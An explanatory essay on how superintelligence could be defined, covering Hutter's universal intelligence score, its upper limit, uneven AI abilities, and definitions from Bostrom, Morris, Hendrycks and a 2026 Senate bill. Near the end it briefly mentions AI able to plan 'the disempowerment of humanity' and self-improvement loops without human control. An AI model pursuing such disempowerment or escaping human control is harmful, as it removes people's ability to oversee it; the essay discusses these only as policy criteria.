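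However, Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that the score can't exceed 1, which at face value would make an explosion impossible. He imagines a chess program whose score rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. We could replace every score $I$ with

$$\frac{1}{1-I},$$

which keeps all chess programs in the same order. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the program now approaches infinity in a finite time, although it plays exactly as before. On the original scale, the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is a tenth of the size of the step from 0.9 to 0.99. On the new scale it is ten times as large.

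Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 more seems only a tiny bit more intelligent. The scale also has a clear interpretation, since equal gaps represent equal amounts of expected reward. But equal gaps don't represent equal amounts of ability. With weights of $2^{-K}$, an agent could gain 0.01 by earning 0.08 more in a single 3-bit environment. It could also gain about 0.01 by going from total failure to complete success in ten 10-bit environments, which most people would consider a much bigger advance.

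Hutter acknowledges that tiny differences in score might matter enormously. In a society of agents all close to AIXI, one with a very slightly higher score might end up with all the power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He calls this analogy weak, but the same problem could arise much lower on the scale. The tasks that tens of thousands of experts can do and one competent person can't, such as designing a new aircraft, may together carry very little weight in the score. Genewein and colleagues assume, without showing it, that AGI and ASI differ significantly in score.

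### How far above humans an agent could be

We can't say how much room there is above the human level without knowing where that level is. Hutter considers whether we are already close to the top. He notes that behaviour people once called irrational often looks rational when we identify the right goal. He doubts that humans are near-optimal, but says he can't rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he sees no good reason to think the series ends with us. This is a reasonable argument about intelligence in the everyday sense, but it doesn't tell us what humans would score.

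Suppose AIXI's score, the highest possible, is 0.8. If people score 0.2, another agent could score up to four times as high as we do. But if people score 0.76, no agent can score more than about 5% higher than we do, and "far above human" would have to mean something else, such as closing most of the remaining gap of 0.04.

The size of the gap also depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy scores almost the maximum on some machine. If human behaviour is computable, as Hutter assumes, then for any person we could choose a machine on which nothing scores noticeably higher than that person. Measured with that machine, no AI system would count as superintelligent, even if AI systems outthought us in every field.

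Once we fix a machine, "above human" is exact because both agents have definite scores. "Far above human" is exact only if someone adds a threshold, and the formula provides no basis for choosing one.

### What an upper limit implies

Hutter uses two games to explain what an upper limit would mean. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a player with a perfect strategy would be as intelligent as possible, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by examining every possible game would take far too much computation. Chess programs can therefore keep getting better without reaching the limit.

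An upper limit is informative when agents can already reach it. If the coins in Legg and Hutter's guessing game are fair, AIXI and a child who always guesses "one" both win half the rounds on average, and no superintelligence could do better. Genewein and colleagues list other limits that would apply to any system, including the speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the time that experiments take.

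Most of these limits are too loose to predict what a real system could achieve. For example, Genewein and colleagues say the limits don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Even a firm limit may make little practical difference. No computer is likely to play provably perfect chess, but ordinary programs already beat every human. To make useful predictions, we would need to know how well a system could do with a realistic amount of computation. Genewein and colleagues suspect that, for many problems, the only way to find out is to develop an approximate solution and run it.

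An intelligence explosion could also level off well below AIXI, and different explosions could level off at different points. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises the tacit assumption that self-improving AI would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. People who assume this may then model the resulting system as perfectly rational or even omniscient.

Hutter is more optimistic about using AIXI as a model. He argues that competition between artificial agents with ever more computing power should make them increasingly like AIXI, so we could learn how a society of these agents would behave by studying AIXI. This may be true in the limit, but we don't know whether any real society would get close enough for the comparison to be useful. According to Genewein and colleagues, the simplest ways to approximate AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to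 make steady gains.

### One number for uneven abilities

A single score is hard to interpret when a system is very good at some things and poor at others. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

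AI systems seem to be weaker at open-ended research. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says his team tested AI agents on such research and found limitations in creativity and judgement, though he thinks these might be overcome soon. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving humans to do the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. This could explain the difference, because settling a mathematical conjecture is an unusually well-specified task.

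AI can contribute substantially to AI research despite these limitations. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figures, according to which AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

Genewein and colleagues reply that uneven abilities are compatible with a smooth underlying score. With ideal algorithms, universal intelligence would rise smoothly as computing power increased, even if performance on particular tasks rose in jumps. They also leave open whether AI is inherently uneven or only looks uneven because we compare it with humans. People recognise faces easily but struggle to multiply two twelve-digit numbers, so a machine that could do both with equal ease would look uneven compared with us.

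The reply is correct, but any set of results has an average, however uneven they are. A single number is more useful if it helps us predict how a system will do on tasks we haven't tested. General intelligence scores do this fairly well for people, whose mental abilities tend to go together. We need evidence, not just the formula, to find out whether the same is true of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues describe "benchmark stitching", a statistical technique that combines many tests so that researchers can compare models on one scale. But people designed most of the tests, so the resulting scale doesn't measure universal intelligence.

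An average also can't express the requirement that a superintelligence be better than humans at virtually everything. Suppose humans score 0.5 in each of ten equally important domains. One system scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth. Another scores 0.82 in all ten. Both average 0.82, but only the second beats humans in every domain. If each score were also the chance of completing a step in that domain, a research project that needed one step from every domain would succeed about 4% of the time with the first system and about 14% with the second.

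Universal intelligence does take account of the whole project, since the project is also an environment. But it is only one of infinitely many environments, and an agent can make up for failing at it by doing better elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues themselves note that agents with similar scores may have very different abilities. So ASI, as they describe it, isn't strictly a region of the scale, because two systems could have the same score even if only one of them was superintelligent.

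### Other ways to draw the line

In 2014, Nick Bostrom gave perhaps the best-known verbal definition, calling a mind superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds" human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest" (reported in Erler and Müller's *AI as IA*, 2025). He deliberately left open how the system works and whether it is conscious. He also allowed for narrower, "domain-specific" superintelligences, and Erler and Müller give Deep Blue as an example. The definition is relevant because it leaves out tasks nobody cares about, but it is much less exact than the formula. Two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it "greatly" exceeds us in "virtually all" domains.

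*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg, replaces "greatly" with percentiles. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one. Unlike with universal intelligence, researchers can test for these levels once they agree on a list of tasks. But percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A system slightly better than the best person at every task and one that could outperform an entire research field would both be "superhuman". Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard for ASI by comparing it with large groups of people.

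Their standard is closer to what people worry about, but nobody could apply it directly. A single ten-year comparison with 20,000 experts would take 200,000 years of work. Genewein and colleagues concede that we might not recognise a superintelligence if somebody gave us one, and that nobody has designed a finite test of general superhuman ability. We could instead compare a system's results with what a real research field achieved between 2010 and 2020, but a system trained on later papers would already know many of the answers. Demis Hassabis has suggested testing whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity, which would avoid this problem. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. The test is demanding and easy to understand, but it covers only one kind of achievement.

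*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, reports a profile as well as a total to show uneven abilities. It takes ten broad abilities from research on human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and the ability to store new long-term memories. Each contributes up to 10%, and a well-educated adult would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new memories. Excelling at mathematics can't make up for a missing ability, because its contribution is capped. This makes the profile a better guide to an AI system's weaknesses than a weighted average without caps. But the scale only measures progress towards the human level, since a system far beyond any human would also score 100%.

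Lawmakers need a definition that courts can enforce. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, gives two ways for a system to count as superintelligent. The first is to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Because matching humans is enough, the bill would treat much of what Genewein and colleagues call AGI as superintelligent. The second is to be capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". This could apply to a dangerous specialist system with very low universal intelligence, but it would be hard to test for that capability safely.

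Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. The sponsors said that today's models can do both, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw existing systems. That is a fair criticism of calling the bill a ban on superintelligence, but a weaker one of the policy, because the sponsors also want to pause advanced AI development.

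Specific traits are easier to check than general intelligence, since an evaluator can test whether a system breaks into a computer. But people could still disagree about whether a company has automated its research when AI does 26% of the work under light supervision. Narayanan argues that regulators should focus on AI that improves itself in a closed loop without human involvement, which he considers a more important and tractable target than superintelligence. An inspector could then check whether people still had enough control over the process without deciding how intelligent the system was.
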